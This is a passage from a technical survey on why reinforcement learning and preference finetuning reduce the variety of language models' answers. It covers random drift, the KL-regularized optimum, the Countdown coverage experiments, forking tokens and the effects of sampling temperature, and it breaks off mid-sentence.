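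This systematic advantage fades as the bad option disappears, because the average reward approaches 1 and the average changes for A and B approach zero. The odds between A and B then change by chance. If A now has a probability of 0.625 and B 0.375, sampling A shifts 0.375 units of logit from B to A, and sampling B shifts 0.625 units the other way. These changes cancel out on average, but each step still moves the odds, and nothing pulls them back toward the middle. Extreme probabilities are also hard to leave. Once A has reached 99%, the learner samples B only about once in 100 steps, and each time it samples A, A becomes slightly more likely.

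Dang and colleagues state a theorem that, without a KL penalty and with a small enough step size η, the probability of one good option tends to 1 with certainty. This is too strong for REINFORCE. Let u be the change in the log-odds in favor of the leading option. The proof requires the average of exp(−u) to be below 1, but it bounds the average of exp(u) instead. With A at 80%, B at 20%, no bad option and η = 1, the average of exp(−u) is 1.53. Once only good options are left, the log-odds of two options follow a fair random walk with bounded steps, which always crosses back eventually. But the waits become so long that the collapse could easily outlast any real training run.

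Random drift doesn't depend on the details of the bandit. Suppose a model uses two methods equally often, and developers repeatedly sample ten solutions and set the model's probability of using each method to that method's share of the sample. Although neither method has an advantage, the chance that two new solutions use different methods falls on average from 50% to 45% after one round and to 17% after ten. Huang and colleagues prove a general version for models that train on their own samples. Even when updates average out to zero, their randomness lowers the expected entropy if entropy is concave along each update. With two options, this condition holds only while neither has a probability above about 82%, so the proof doesn't cover the final stage of a collapse.

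They also tried giving every sample a reward of −1. Their theory predicts that entropy still falls on average, through rare but large drops, even though one would expect variety to increase because common answers get pushed down most often. Their experiments showed such drops. In ordinary reinforcement learning, techniques that reduce noise in the updates also slowed the loss of entropy.

### From a bandit to a language model

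Many RLVR systems use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each rollout's reward with the average for its group. *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that a group produces no update if all its rollouts get the same reward. In the bandit, this stops the random drift once the bad option is gone. GRPO narrows the choice in groups that contain both successes and failures. Every success gets the same credit, so an option that appears three times gains more than one that appears once. If 1% of rollouts are wrong, only about 8% of groups of eight will contain a mistake. GRPO should therefore do most of its narrowing while the model still makes mistakes fairly often.

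A language model also has no separate logit for each method. Thousands of differently worded reasoning chains can express the same method, and all of them depend on the same weights. Unlike in the bandit, reinforcing a method on one problem can make it more likely on others.

Which answers a finetuned model settles on may depend more on its pretrained weights than on chance. *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?* (2026) reports experiments in artificial settings with transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Without a KL penalty, the models collapsed even without sampling noise. Models that shared the same pretraining collapsed onto the same tokens even when the later training used different random seeds, while separately pretrained models collapsed differently. Pretraining therefore determined the outcome in these transformers, unlike in the bandit, where chance can decide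 which option wins. Models in which only the output layer was trained did not collapse within 5,000 steps.

Reinforcement learning on a real model can also keep narrowing its answers after its accuracy has nearly stopped improving. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH training problems for 20 epochs, with eight rollouts per problem. The share of training weight on problems with seven or eight correct rollouts rose from 16% to 64%. Between epochs 5 and 20, average pass@1 on Minerva and OlympiadBench rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

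They argue that once the model solves a problem in even one of eight rollouts, further training on that problem can barely raise pass@256. If the true success rate is one in eight, the chance of failing all 256 attempts is already about 1 in 700 trillion. Updates on such problems can still concentrate the model on the solutions it already produces most often. To test this, they updated the model only on problems with no successes in eight rollouts, and pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. When they trained on problems with higher success rates instead, pass@256 fell, and it fell further as the success rate increased. This is good evidence that continued training on solved problems causes much of the loss. It also complicates the view that reinforcement learning merely narrows what a model can do. Early in ordinary training, the model became able to solve some problems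 that the base model had failed 256 times, although it lost the ability to solve a larger number of others.

### The optimum with a KL penalty

A KL penalty changes the objective, so it also changes which distribution is best. For a single prompt, let π(y) be the model's probability of giving answer y, π_ref(y) the reference model's probability, R(y) the reward, and β the strength of the penalty. Training tries to maximize

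J(π) = Σ π(y) R(y) − β Σ π(y) ln[π(y) / π_ref(y)]

To find the best π, define a new distribution

G(y) = π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives R(y) = β ln[G(y)/π_ref(y)] + β ln Z. Substituting this into J gives

J(π) = β ln Z − β Σ π(y) ln[π(y) / G(y)]

The last sum is the KL divergence of π from G, which is never negative and equals zero only when π and G are identical. The unique optimum is therefore G, which is the reference probability times exp(reward/β), rescaled to sum to 1.

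Z cancels when we compare two answers a and b:

G(a)/G(b) = [π_ref(a)/π_ref(b)] × exp([R(a) − R(b)]/β)

If both answers get the same reward, the exponential is 1 and their probabilities keep their original ratio for any β. In the earlier example, the optimum at β = 0.1 gives A 62.5% and B 37.5%, which is the original 5-to-3 ratio, and gives the bad option a probability of about 1 in 90,000. But if A's reward is 0.5 higher than B's at the same β, the odds of A over B grow by a factor of exp(5), about 148.

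GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use this formula to argue that diversity collapse is often the correct solution to the problem developers have set. With β = 0.001, a value they describe as common, a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds of the better answer over the worse one by exp(100), or more than 10^43. A better optimizer or more computing power would only bring the model closer to a single answer. At larger values of β, the penalty can instead keep the model preferring a common answer over a better one. In one of their simulations, the more common of two good answers earned a reward of 0.75 and the rarer one earned 1. The formula predicted that the model would switch to preferring the rarer answer as β fell below 0.132, and it switched between 0.15 and 0.10.

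Their title fits less well when all correct answers earn the same reward, as they usually do in RLVR. The optimum then keeps correct answers in the same proportions as the reference model. A rare correct method stays rare relative to the others, which GX-Chen and colleagues count as a failure, but the optimum preserves the variety of correct answers that the reference model had. Dang and colleagues likewise conclude that if REINFORCE with a KL penalty converges in the bandit, the good options keep their original proportions.

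Under the same formula, every answer that the reference model could give keeps a nonzero probability. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from this, that a KL penalty prevents collapse, but an answer with a probability of 10^−43 will never appear in practice.

### Collapse beyond the optimum

GX-Chen and colleagues also trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to output either 1 or 2, and rewarded both answers equally. Across several penalty strengths and random seeds, all but one of the standard runs ended up producing only 1s or only 2s. Most settled on 1, which the original model already favored. The optimum can explain why the model still preferred 1, but not why some runs settled on 2, because equal rewards should never make the less likely answer the favorite. Those runs look more like random drift, which the penalty was too weak to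 prevent.

Another test suggests that real training can also stop well short of the optimum. GX-Chen and colleagues used GRPO to train a 1.7-billion-parameter model on chat prompts, with another model scoring the answers. Embedding diversity fell from 0.220 to 0.193, but the average number of distinct kinds of answer hardly changed, going from 4.01 to 3.96. When rewards vary from answer to answer, training with a weak penalty would eventually concentrate probability on almost a single answer, so the formula predicts the direction of training better than the state of a finished model.

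Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, attributes some collapse to limits on what the model can represent. With a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for others, weakening the penalty moves the optimum toward the reference model with its wrong answers removed. A language model may be unable to represent this distribution exactly, because it would have to adjust its probabilities at every point where correct and incorrect reasoning chains diverge. It can much more easily put nearly all its probability on one correct chain.

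Dymetman illustrates this with sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, where a sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match. The model generates each token using only the previous one, so it can't use the first token when generating the third. At β = 0.2, 97% of its probability went to 000, 111 and 222, which it can produce by copying the previous token. At β = 0.1, 97% went to 000 alone, although nine sequences are correct.

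The model's limits explain why it lost the other six correct sequences, but not why it lost 111 and 222. A model that copies any first token twice is always correct and keeps all three repeated-token sequences. It would also score better on Dymetman's objective because it stays closer to the reference. Sampling noise wasn't responsible either, since Dymetman computed every update exactly. The loss probably comes from the path of training, because a sequence that starts with a higher probability gains more from each step, as A does in the bandit.

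Researchers disagree about how much the type of KL divergence contributes to the loss of diversity. The standard objective minimizes the reverse KL divergence, which heavily penalizes a model for giving answers that are unlikely under the target distribution but only lightly for missing some likely ones. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, argue that this makes reinforcement learning concentrate on parts of the target and neglect others. GX-Chen and colleagues question the common belief that reverse KL has this effect in general. They argue that it occurs when a model is too inflexible to match the target, and that a flexible model can match a varied target with forward or reverse KL. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether a large language model is flexible enough in practice. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement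 Learning* (2026) instead attributes the collapse to maximizing average reward, and treats the KL penalty as a way to counteract it that needs careful tuning.

Many developers no longer offset this loss of diversity with a KL penalty. According to *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*, early RLVR recipes used penalties of 0.04 and 0.001, and most current ones have dropped the term.

### Preference data and DPO

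DPO has no explicit reward, but Rafailov and colleagues derived it from the same KL-regularized optimum. They assume that the probability that a rater prefers answer a to answer b is the logistic function of R(a) − R(b). A reward gap of 0.5 then means that about 62% of raters prefer a. At β = 0.1, the optimum responds to this mild preference by multiplying the odds of a over b by 148. If the data contain only one judgment for a pair, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so no finite gap minimizes it, as with the linear classifier.

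Training can reduce the DPO loss just by making the rejected answer less likely, which is useful if that answer is wrong. But a rater may have rejected a correct solution because its explanation was clumsy, and DPO can then make the solution's method less likely along with its wording.

Raters may also prefer text that feels familiar, as people often do with other things they have encountered before. Suppose the reward contains an extra term α ln π_ref(y), which is larger for more typical answers. Among answers of equal quality, the optimum is then proportional to

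π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β)

This is the temperature formula applied to whole answers, with T = 1/(1 + α/β). If α equals β, T is 0.5, and the probabilities of three equally good answers change from 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 to 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02. Even a slight preference for familiar answers can have a large effect when β is small. In a real model, the size of the effect depends on the data and the length of training. DPO's measured effect on Olmo 3 ranged from slight in Think to substantial in Instruct.

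### Narrowing that training is meant to cause

Some loss of variety is simply the removal of wrong answers. Huang and colleagues make this precise by splitting the entropy of a model's answers to a problem into three parts:

H = h(ρ) + ρ H_correct + (1 − ρ) H_wrong

Here ρ is the probability of a correct answer, h(ρ) is the entropy of the split between correct and wrong answers, and H_correct and H_wrong are the entropies within each group. In their experiments with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, wrong answers usually had several times the entropy of correct ones, because there are many more ways to be wrong.

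Suppose the entropy is 2 nats among a model's correct answers and 6 nats among its wrong ones, and training raises accuracy from 40% to 80% without changing the variety within either group. Total entropy still falls from 5.1 to 3.3 nats. Falling entropy during training is therefore weak evidence of diversity collapse. But changes in accuracy alone can't explain why pass@k falls on problems that a model used to solve.

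Sha and colleagues estimated how much narrowing greater accuracy requires. If k of the n legal moves in a position are optimal and a model chooses an optimal one with probability p, its entropy in bits can be at most

h(p) + p log₂ k + (1 − p) log₂(n − k)

where h(p) is also in bits. The maximum occurs when the model spreads its good choices evenly over the good moves and its mistakes evenly over the bad ones. With three optimal moves out of seven and 90% accuracy, it is 2.1 bits. A model that always plays the same optimal move is more accurate still, but its entropy is zero, while a perfect player could have up to 1.6 bits.

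In the games, the entropy of models trained on single moves fell well below this limit within the first few epochs, often before the models had become very accurate. Sha and colleagues estimated entropy from only eight samples per position, which could make the estimate several tenths of a bit too low. This error would exaggerate the gap for a varied model, but it can't explain why models became almost deterministic in positions with several equally good moves.

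## Where in a reasoning chain is the variety lost?

In reinforcement learning, much of the variety disappears at the start of the chain, when the model chooses an approach. The clearest evidence comes from a number puzzle, where a trained model could sometimes complete approaches it no longer started. Longer mathematical solutions have more places to change approach and more chances to make a mistake after a good start.

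### A puzzle with a complete list of solutions

Zhou and Li studied Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines three or four numbers to reach a target, using each number exactly once. The player may add, subtract, multiply, divide and use parentheses. For example, 4, 5, 7 and 9 can make 24 as 4 × 7 + 5 − 9, 4 × 9 − 5 − 7 or (9 − 5) × 7 − 4. Because there are so few numbers, a program can list every solution, counting expressions that differ only in the order of a sum or product as one. This list lets researchers measure solution coverage, the share of all valid solutions that appears among a model's samples.

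Zhou and Li group the solutions into families by their first number and operator. Here, 4 × 7 + 5 − 9 and 4 × 9 − 5 − 7 belong to the family "4 ×", and (9 − 5) × 7 − 4 belongs to "9 −". Their 150 test problems had about 2.5 families each. The probability of solving a problem through a particular family is

P(start in the family) × P(finish correctly after that start)

A family of approaches can disappear from a model's answers because the model no longer starts with it, or because the model starts with it and then goes wrong.

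### Higher accuracy and lower coverage

Zhou and Li trained Qwen2.5-3B on the puzzle with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far each update can move the model. They also used 135 of the problems to test public checkpoints from a GRPO run that started from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They sampled 320 answers per problem at T = 0.7 with top-p 0.9.

| Checkpoint | pass@1 | pass@64 | Solution coverage |
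|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, base model | 0.001 | 0.076 | 0.097 |
| PPO, step 50 | 0.051 | 0.500 | 0.337 |
| PPO, step 150 | 0.323 | 0.441 | 0.152 |
| PPO, step 275 | 0.285 | 0.376 | 0.111 |
| GRPO, step 25 | 0.121 | 0.633 | 0.467 |
| GRPO, step 450 | 0.429 | 0.570 | 0.268 |

In the PPO run, coverage rose at first because the base model rarely wrote an answer in the required format. Between steps 50 and 275, coverage fell by two thirds while pass@1 rose five- to sixfold. Zhou and Li write "more than fiftyfold", but their figures contradict this. In the GRPO run, coverage fell by 43% while pass@1 more than tripled.

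At step 275, the PPO model solved 58 problems in 74% of attempts and never solved the other 92, a split that its average accuracy obscures. It had solved 33 of those 92 at step 50, but now solved none of the 33 even with 2,048 attempts per problem. It no longer gave a readable answer to any of them, so a formatting failure may be part of the cause. But coverage also fell from 0.564 to 0.286 on the 58 problems it could still solve, so the lost problems can't account for the whole decline.

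### Starting a route and completing it

Zhou and Li took valid solutions written by their program and computed each token's probability at an early and a late checkpoint. In the PPO run, the log-probability of tokens before the first operator fell by an average of 4.50 nats, a factor of about 90 in probability. For later tokens it fell by 0.28 nats, a factor of 1.3. In the GRPO run, the drops were 8.08 and 0.71 nats. The average drop per token was therefore 16 times larger before the first operator than for later tokens under PPO, and 11 times larger under GRPO.

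These ratios exaggerate the role of the opening, because it contains far fewer tokens than the rest of the solution. Under PPO, the opening lost 8.5 nats in total and the rest lost 3.1, so the opening accounts for about three quarters of the drop. Some of the opening's drop may also reflect its wording. The token with the largest drop typically had a probability of about 1 in 5,400 at the early checkpoint, which suggests that the model seldom began a solution the way the program did.

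A more direct test was to write the opening for the model, ending the prompt with a phrase such as "Let me try: 4 ×" and leaving the model to complete the solution. The table shows how often it reached a valid solution in the chosen family.

| Opening supplied | PPO, step 50 | PPO, step 275 | GRPO, step 25 | GRPO, step 450 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.009 | 0.018 | 0.056 | 0.104 |
| First number and operator | 0.113 | 0.212 | 0.131 | 0.188 |
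| Complete first calculation | 0.102 | 0.276 | 0.143 | 0.225 |

Random arithmetic after the supplied opening would succeed about 7% of the time, and the late PPO model succeeded roughly three times as often. It also completed supplied openings more often than the early model did, although it produced a narrower range of openings on its own. In a related test that gave the hint after a failed attempt, supplying only the first number or a general plan hardly helped.

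The rise from 0.018 to 0.212 probably overstates the effect of supplying an opening. Without one, the PPO model found a valid solution in only 6% of attempts with this prompt, compared with its usual 28.5%, so the prompt seems to have lowered its success rate. The GRPO model solved problems at its usual rate without an opening, and its success in the chosen family less than doubled when it was given one.

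Late in training, the PPO model could still complete lost routes that it had once used fairly often, but it couldn't reliably complete most of the rarer ones. Zhou and Li found 28 families in which the model started at least 5% of its samples at step 50 but none of 320 samples at step 275. When they supplied the opening, the step-275 model completed these families 53% of the time, compared with 48% for the step-50 model. Across a broader set of 276 families that the step-275 model never started in, its completion rate was only 9%.

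### Ways to reopen the lost routes

If the model loses variety mainly in its choice of starting route, changes that affect the opening should recover the most solutions. Zhou and Li compared several changes to the late PPO model on 100 problems, with 64 samples each.

| Change | pass@1 | Solution coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (step 275, T = 0.7) | 0.278 | 0.111 |
| Ask for a different method | 0.282 | 0.125 |
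| Force a different first operator | 0.286 | 0.104 |
| Raise the temperature to 1.0 | 0.264 | 0.127 |
| Mix in step-50 logits during the answer | 0.269 | 0.105 |
| Mix in step-50 logits during the reasoning | 0.277 | 0.124 |
| Average layers 20–28 with step 50 | 0.305 | 0.152 |
| Take half the samples from step 50 | 0.161 | 0.211 |

Averaging the weights of some late layers with their values from step 50 raised coverage by 37%. Pass@1 also rose, though that could be due to chance. Splitting the samples between the two checkpoints recovered the most solutions, but pass@1 fell sharply because the step-50 model was so inaccurate. Developers can also use a related technique, averaging whole models, after supervised finetuning.

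The other results fit the explanation less well. Zhou and Li count prompting for a different method as a failure and mixing logits during reasoning as a success, but the two raised coverage by almost the same amount (0.014 and 0.013, respectively). The gain from prompting was more uncertain and could be zero.

Raising the temperature to 1.0 increased coverage by 0.016 and lowered pass@1 by 0.014. This one setting is weak evidence about temperature in general, and a wider sweep in the paper's appendix had more favorable results. With 320 samples for each of 150 problems, the model's coverage rose from 0.108 at T = 0.7 to 0.194 at T = 2.0, while pass@1 fell from 0.284 to 0.238. The T = 2.0 setting replaced top-p with min-p, which discards tokens that are much less likely than the top one. Without either filter, pass@1 at T = 2.0 fell to 0.009. A high temperature could recover over a third of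 the coverage lost since step 50, but only with a suitable filter. Removing top-p while keeping the temperature at 0.7 also raised coverage, to 0.138, so the standard sampling settings excluded some solutions that the model could still produce.

The sweep and the intervention table used different numbers of samples and problems, so they can't show whether a high temperature or layer averaging works better. Both also tested a small model on a single kind of puzzle, and it failed more than 70% of its attempts. A high temperature could reduce accuracy more in a model that was more accurate to begin with.

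Another approach was to divide the attempts evenly among all the openings that lead to a solution. For the same number of tokens, this raised coverage by 0.077 over ordinary sampling at step 275 but made no difference at step 50, before the model's openings had narrowed. It requires a program that can identify those openings in advance, which is rarely available outside puzzles.

### The first words of an answer

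Other models also lose much of their variety at the start of an answer. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) measured the effective number of plausible next tokens in Llama models before and after finetuning to follow instructions and suit human preferences. Finetuning usually reduced this number by a factor of two to five, and at the start of the answer it could fall from 12 to 1.2. Base models also became more predictable as they wrote, so they had more variety to lose at the start.

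Reinforcement learning can have a similar effect. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, applied GRPO directly to Qwen3-4B-Base and sampled 16 answers to each of 120 AIME problems. The base model produced an average of 15.6 distinct openings (the first 300 characters) per problem, while the trained model produced 3.2 and typically began "Alright, I have this problem". The number of distinct final answers fell much less, from 9.4 to 8.0. Part of the narrowing was therefore stylistic, although some of the varied answers that remained were wrong.

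Even a stylistic first word can influence the rest of a solution. Kim and No (2026), in *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*, made Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct begin its GSM8K solutions with each of its 20 most probable first tokens. The top token had an average probability of 65% and the 20th about 1 in 77,000, but accuracy was 87.7% after the top token and 85.4% after the 20th. The solutions also differed more in meaning than ordinary samples did, even with the first token removed. The comparison used a general measure of meaning, so it doesn't show that the model used different methods.

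Kim and No also found that reinforcement learning made the top token even more likely. They calculate that at a temperature of 2, eight samples would have only a 1.4% chance of including the 20th-ranked token, and the higher temperature would also disturb every later step.

The opening accounts for only part of what training changes. Zhang and colleagues found that forcing the base model to begin with "Alright" recovered 35% of the accuracy gained in training. They then built a hybrid that sampled from the base model except where the two models disagreed about the most likely token, in which case it used the trained model's top choice. Only about 4% of the tokens came from the trained model, but the hybrid recovered 90% of the gain. It also produced 9.7 distinct openings per 16 answers, although every answer began with "Alright". With 256 attempts, it solved 67.5% of the problems, compared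 with 61.4% for the trained model and 61.6% for the base model. The hybrid is more a research tool than a practical remedy because it runs both models for every token, but its results show that most of the accuracy gain doesn't require all of the narrowing.

*Sparse but Critical* (2026) maps how finetuning changes next-token probabilities along the whole reasoning chain in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. Reinforcement learning left these probabilities almost unchanged at more than 83% of positions with one training method and more than 98% with another. On average, the changes were largest near the beginning and rose slightly again at the end, but individual chains also had large changes at scattered points in the middle. Supervised finetuning changed many more positions throughout the answer, so its changes may be less concentrated at the beginning.

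### Forking tokens

*Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) proposed that replacing one token with a likely alternative can substantially change the rest of the text, as when a character wakes up in a spaceship instead of a hotel. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) looked for such "forking tokens" in reasoning chains by measuring the entropy of each next-token choice in over a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote on AIME problems. More than half of the tokens had an entropy below 0.01, and only a fifth were above 0.672. The high-entropy tokens included "wait", "however" and "suppose", while the lowest-entropy ones mainly completed words, code or formulas.

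Wang and colleagues then set separate temperatures for the most uncertain fifth of positions and for the rest. Raising the temperature at the uncertain positions gave much better results than raising it elsewhere. Raising it elsewhere could make the output nonsensical. Lowering it did more harm at the uncertain positions than elsewhere. A uniform temperature adds randomness to routine steps as well as to real decisions.

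When Wang and colleagues restricted reinforcement learning updates to the same tokens, the most uncertain fifth, a 32-billion-parameter model scored 63.5% on AIME 2024, compared with 55.8% when they trained on all tokens. The restriction improved an 8-billion-parameter model only slightly. Training on only the other four fifths worked much worse.

Reinforcement learning doesn't always make a model more certain at forks. Their training used DAPO, a variant of GRPO that drops the KL penalty and allows larger increases in the probability of unlikely tokens. About 87% of the positions that were most uncertain in the base model remained among the most uncertain after training, and entropy at those positions tended to rise. But higher entropy there doesn't prove that the model uses more varied methods.

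High entropy is an unreliable sign of a real fork. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that most planning tokens have high entropy, but that fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens are planning tokens. Many of the others only vary the phrasing. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives the example of a model that is uncertain whether to write "company" or "company's", a choice that doesn't affect the solution. The paper tests for real forks by replacing uncertain tokens and generating new continuations to see whether the outcome changes. The benefit of training on uncertain tokens also depends on the task. In *Entropy Is Not Enough* (2026), it helped in mathematics, but training on all tokens worked better in visual reasoning.

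Wrong answers also inflate token entropy averaged over whole chains. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) found this with six training objectives at two model sizes. The estimated range of correct methods shrank in every trained model for which the paper could report it.

### Completing a route in longer mathematics

A solution to a GSM8K or MATH500 problem can continue for hundreds of tokens after the opening, compared with only six to ten tokens of calculation in Countdown. Zhou and Li tested whether a model could still complete these longer solutions from openings it rarely used. They used SimpleRL, the Qwen model whose first calculations had narrowed on six benchmarks, and asked it to continue from up to two of the base model's most common first calculations for each problem. SimpleRL completed the solution from calculations absent from all 64 of its free samples 85% of the time on GSM8K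 and 71% on MATH500, compared with 86% and 72% for all supplied calculations. It could therefore complete most of these routes as well as those it generated itself, although rarer openings might have been harder.

The lower rate on MATH500 suggests that difficulty completing a route starts to limit models as problems get harder. Zhou and Li found related evidence by giving models partly completed Countdown solutions. Training had made the models better at finishing these solutions, but the advantage shrank when more of the calculation remained.

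Qin, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Elements of Problem Solving*, also found that completion was the main obstacle to accuracy. They asked GPT-4.1-mini whether chains on MATH-500 included the key steps of a reference solution and, if so, whether the model had carried them out correctly. Even a model with 0.5 billion parameters usually found a valid plan, but small models often made mistakes carrying it out. GRPO improved execution more than planning. In one problem, the chance of a correct answer depended heavily on whether the model wrote "unit" or "block", a choice with no mathematical significance. Because Qin and colleagues compared each chain with a single reference solution, they measured whether a model found that solution, not how many different solutions it could find. Their result is compatible with Zhou and Li's, since a model can execute its plans better while choosing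 among fewer of them.

Extra attempts sometimes work better when they branch off after the very start of a reasoning chain. *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026) started new attempts from different points in an existing chain and chose the final answer by majority vote. On AIME problems, branching very early often lowered accuracy. On AIME 2024, 83% of the method's branching points came during or just after a key reasoning step, often in the middle of an equation.

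## What does a higher temperature do to a finetuned model's probabilities?

A higher temperature makes a finetuned model more likely to try methods it rarely uses, but also more likely to make a mistake at every step of its reasoning. In a long chain of reasoning, the extra mistakes can quickly outweigh the extra variety.

### One opening and 100 routine steps

Suppose a finetuned model can solve a problem by two good methods, and it starts with one 99% of the time and the other 1% of the time. A hundred routine steps follow, such as copying a number or finishing a sum. At each step, the right token has a probability of 0.999, and 1,000 wrong tokens share the remaining 0.001 equally. The last column of the table gives the chance that an attempt uses the rare method and makes no mistake.

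| Temperature | Rare method at the opening | Error at each routine step | No error in 100 steps | Rare method and no error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.1% | 90% | 0.90% |
| 1.1 | 1.5% | 0.35% | 70% | 1.06% |
| 1.2 | 2.1% | 1.0% | 37% | 0.79% |
| 1.5 | 4.5% | 9.1% | 0.007% | 0.0003% |
| 2 | 9.1% | 50% | about 0 | about 0 |

Raising the temperature from T = 1 to T = 2 makes the rare method nine times as likely and makes an error at a routine step 500 times as likely. Correct solutions by the rare method are most common near T = 1.1, where they are less than 20% more frequent than at T = 1. At that temperature, the share of attempts that contain a mistake has tripled from 10% to 30%.

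Errors grow so fast because there are many wrong tokens and each one is very unlikely. If n equally likely wrong tokens share a total probability of ε, the odds of an error at temperature T are

n^(1 − 1/T) × [ε / (1 − ε)]^(1/T)

If a model gives the correct token a probability of 0.999 and a single wrong token 0.001, sampling at T = 2 raises the error rate to about 3%. If 1,000 wrong tokens share that 0.001 equally, the odds of an error at T = 2 are about 32 times higher (the square root of 1,000), and the error rate is 50%.

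The example is too pessimistic in some ways. A reasoning model can notice a wrong step and correct it, and many unlikely tokens are harmless rewordings. Most software can also discard unlikely tokens before sampling. At T = 2, each wrong token is 0.1% as likely as the right one, while the rare opening is 10% as likely as the common one, so a cutoff between these values would remove every error and keep both methods. But real probabilities rarely have such a clear gap between them, and the example also leaves out the possibility that one mistake makes later steps less certain.

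### Why one temperature can't target the useful steps

If T = 2 applied only to the opening and T = 1 to everything else, 8.3% of attempts would reach a correct solution by the rare method, about nine times as many as before, and 90% of attempts would still be free of mistakes. This is consistent with the separate-temperature experiment by Wang, Yu and colleagues, in which extra randomness did much less harm at uncertain positions than at routine ones.

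It is hard to know at which steps to raise the temperature. In their data, the fifth of tokens with the highest entropy all had an entropy above 0.672. The opening in the example has an entropy of only 0.056, because finetuning has put almost all the probability on one method. A rule that raises the temperature only where entropy is high would therefore leave it unchanged at this opening. *Adaptive Decoding via Latent Preference Optimization* (2024) describes a trained module that chooses a separate temperature for each token from the model's internal state. Such a module could in principle learn where variety is useful, but it needs to be trained first.

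Temperature also never changes the ranking of the tokens, so it can't put a valid method ahead of a more likely mistake. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) report in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that, of all distributions with a given entropy, the one temperature produces is the closest to the original in KL divergence. Temperature therefore adds randomness while otherwise changing the model's preferences, including its mistaken ones, as little as possible.

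### Changing each token or the whole chain

The usual temperature setting acts on one token at a time. Applying the same formula to the probabilities of whole chains usually gives different results. Suppose a model opens with method A 70% of the time and method B 30% of the time, and that A has two equally likely continuations while B has only one. At a temperature of 2, the usual setting lowers A's share to about 60%, while applying the formula to whole chains lowers it to about 68%.

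| | A, first way | A, second way | B | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 1.096 |
| T = 2 on each token | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 1.090 |
| T = 2 on whole chains | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 1.098 |

With T = 2 on each token, B goes from the least likely chain to the most likely, even though the ranking of tokens at each step hasn't changed. The entropy of the chains also falls slightly despite the higher temperature, because probability moves from the method with two continuations to the method with one. Mattei and Loureiro give a similar two-token example to challenge the common claim that a higher temperature always increases a language model's diversity. They leave open whether the effect matters in real models.

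*Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply* (2026) gives the formula behind the difference. When temperature applies to whole chains, the probability of choosing token v next is proportional to

p(v)^(1/T) × Σ_u p(u | v)^(1/T)

where the sum runs over every possible continuation u. Above T = 1, the sum is larger for tokens whose continuations are more spread out. At T = 2 it is √2 for method A and 1 for method B. Ordinary temperature omits the sum, which for a real model has far too many terms to calculate. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) concludes that no method can match the chain-level distribution without information about what follows each candidate token.

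Shih, Sadigh and Ermon (2023), in *Long Horizon Temperature Scaling*, call the token-by-token version "myopic" and finetune models to approximate the chain-level one. Their models produced better samples than ordinary temperature scaling did. But even an exact chain-level temperature wouldn't solve the problem of the 100 routine steps. The continuations of both methods in that problem are equally uncertain, so the sums are equal and the two kinds of temperature give identical results. When the results differ, a high chain-level temperature favors openings with more uncertain continuations. They may be uncertain because there are many good ways to continue or because the model's reasoning tends to go wrong.

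Recent work on reasoning mostly uses chain-level temperatures below 1 to make base models more accurate. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, show that a low chain-level temperature favors tokens with a few very likely continuations, while an ordinary low temperature can favor tokens with many unlikely ones. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, find that the sharpened distribution differs from the base model's mainly at a few clusters of uncertain decision points. This supports treating decisions and routine steps differently, but the evidence comes from sharpening a varied model, not from restoring variety to a collapsed one.

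### Precision and recall for generated text

*Improving Diversity in Language Models* (Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues, 2025) analyzes temperature with two measures. Precision is the share of a model's output that is plausible under a reference distribution, such as human writing. Recall is the share of the reference distribution that the model covers. Unlike entropy, recall doesn't rise when a model produces random text, because such text isn't in the reference distribution.

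The simplest definition of recall counts a text as covered if the model gives it any probability at all. The softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so by this definition every language model would have perfect recall at any temperature. Verine and colleagues therefore use a version that compares probabilities. For a reference distribution P, a model Q and a number λ, it defines

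precision = Σ min( λ P(x), Q(x) )

recall = Σ min( P(x), Q(x)/λ )

with a large λ for precision and a small one for recall. At λ = 0.1, the model fully covers a text if it gives the text at least a tenth of its reference probability. Below that, the text counts in part.

We can apply these measures to the earlier example with a reference that gives each of the two correct chains a probability of one half. With a very large λ, precision is the chance of no error, which only falls as the temperature rises. Recall at λ = 0.1 is 0.59 at T = 1, 0.61 at T = 1.1, 0.58 at T = 1.2 and less than 0.001 at T = 1.5. It rises at first because the rare method gains coverage while the common method stays fully covered. It then falls because errors take up so much probability that the model covers almost none of either method.

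### Why recall rises and then falls

Verine and colleagues trace the fall to the sparsity of valid text. In most contexts, grammar and meaning rule out nearly the whole vocabulary, but the softmax still gives every excluded token some probability. They prove that precision at temperature T can't exceed

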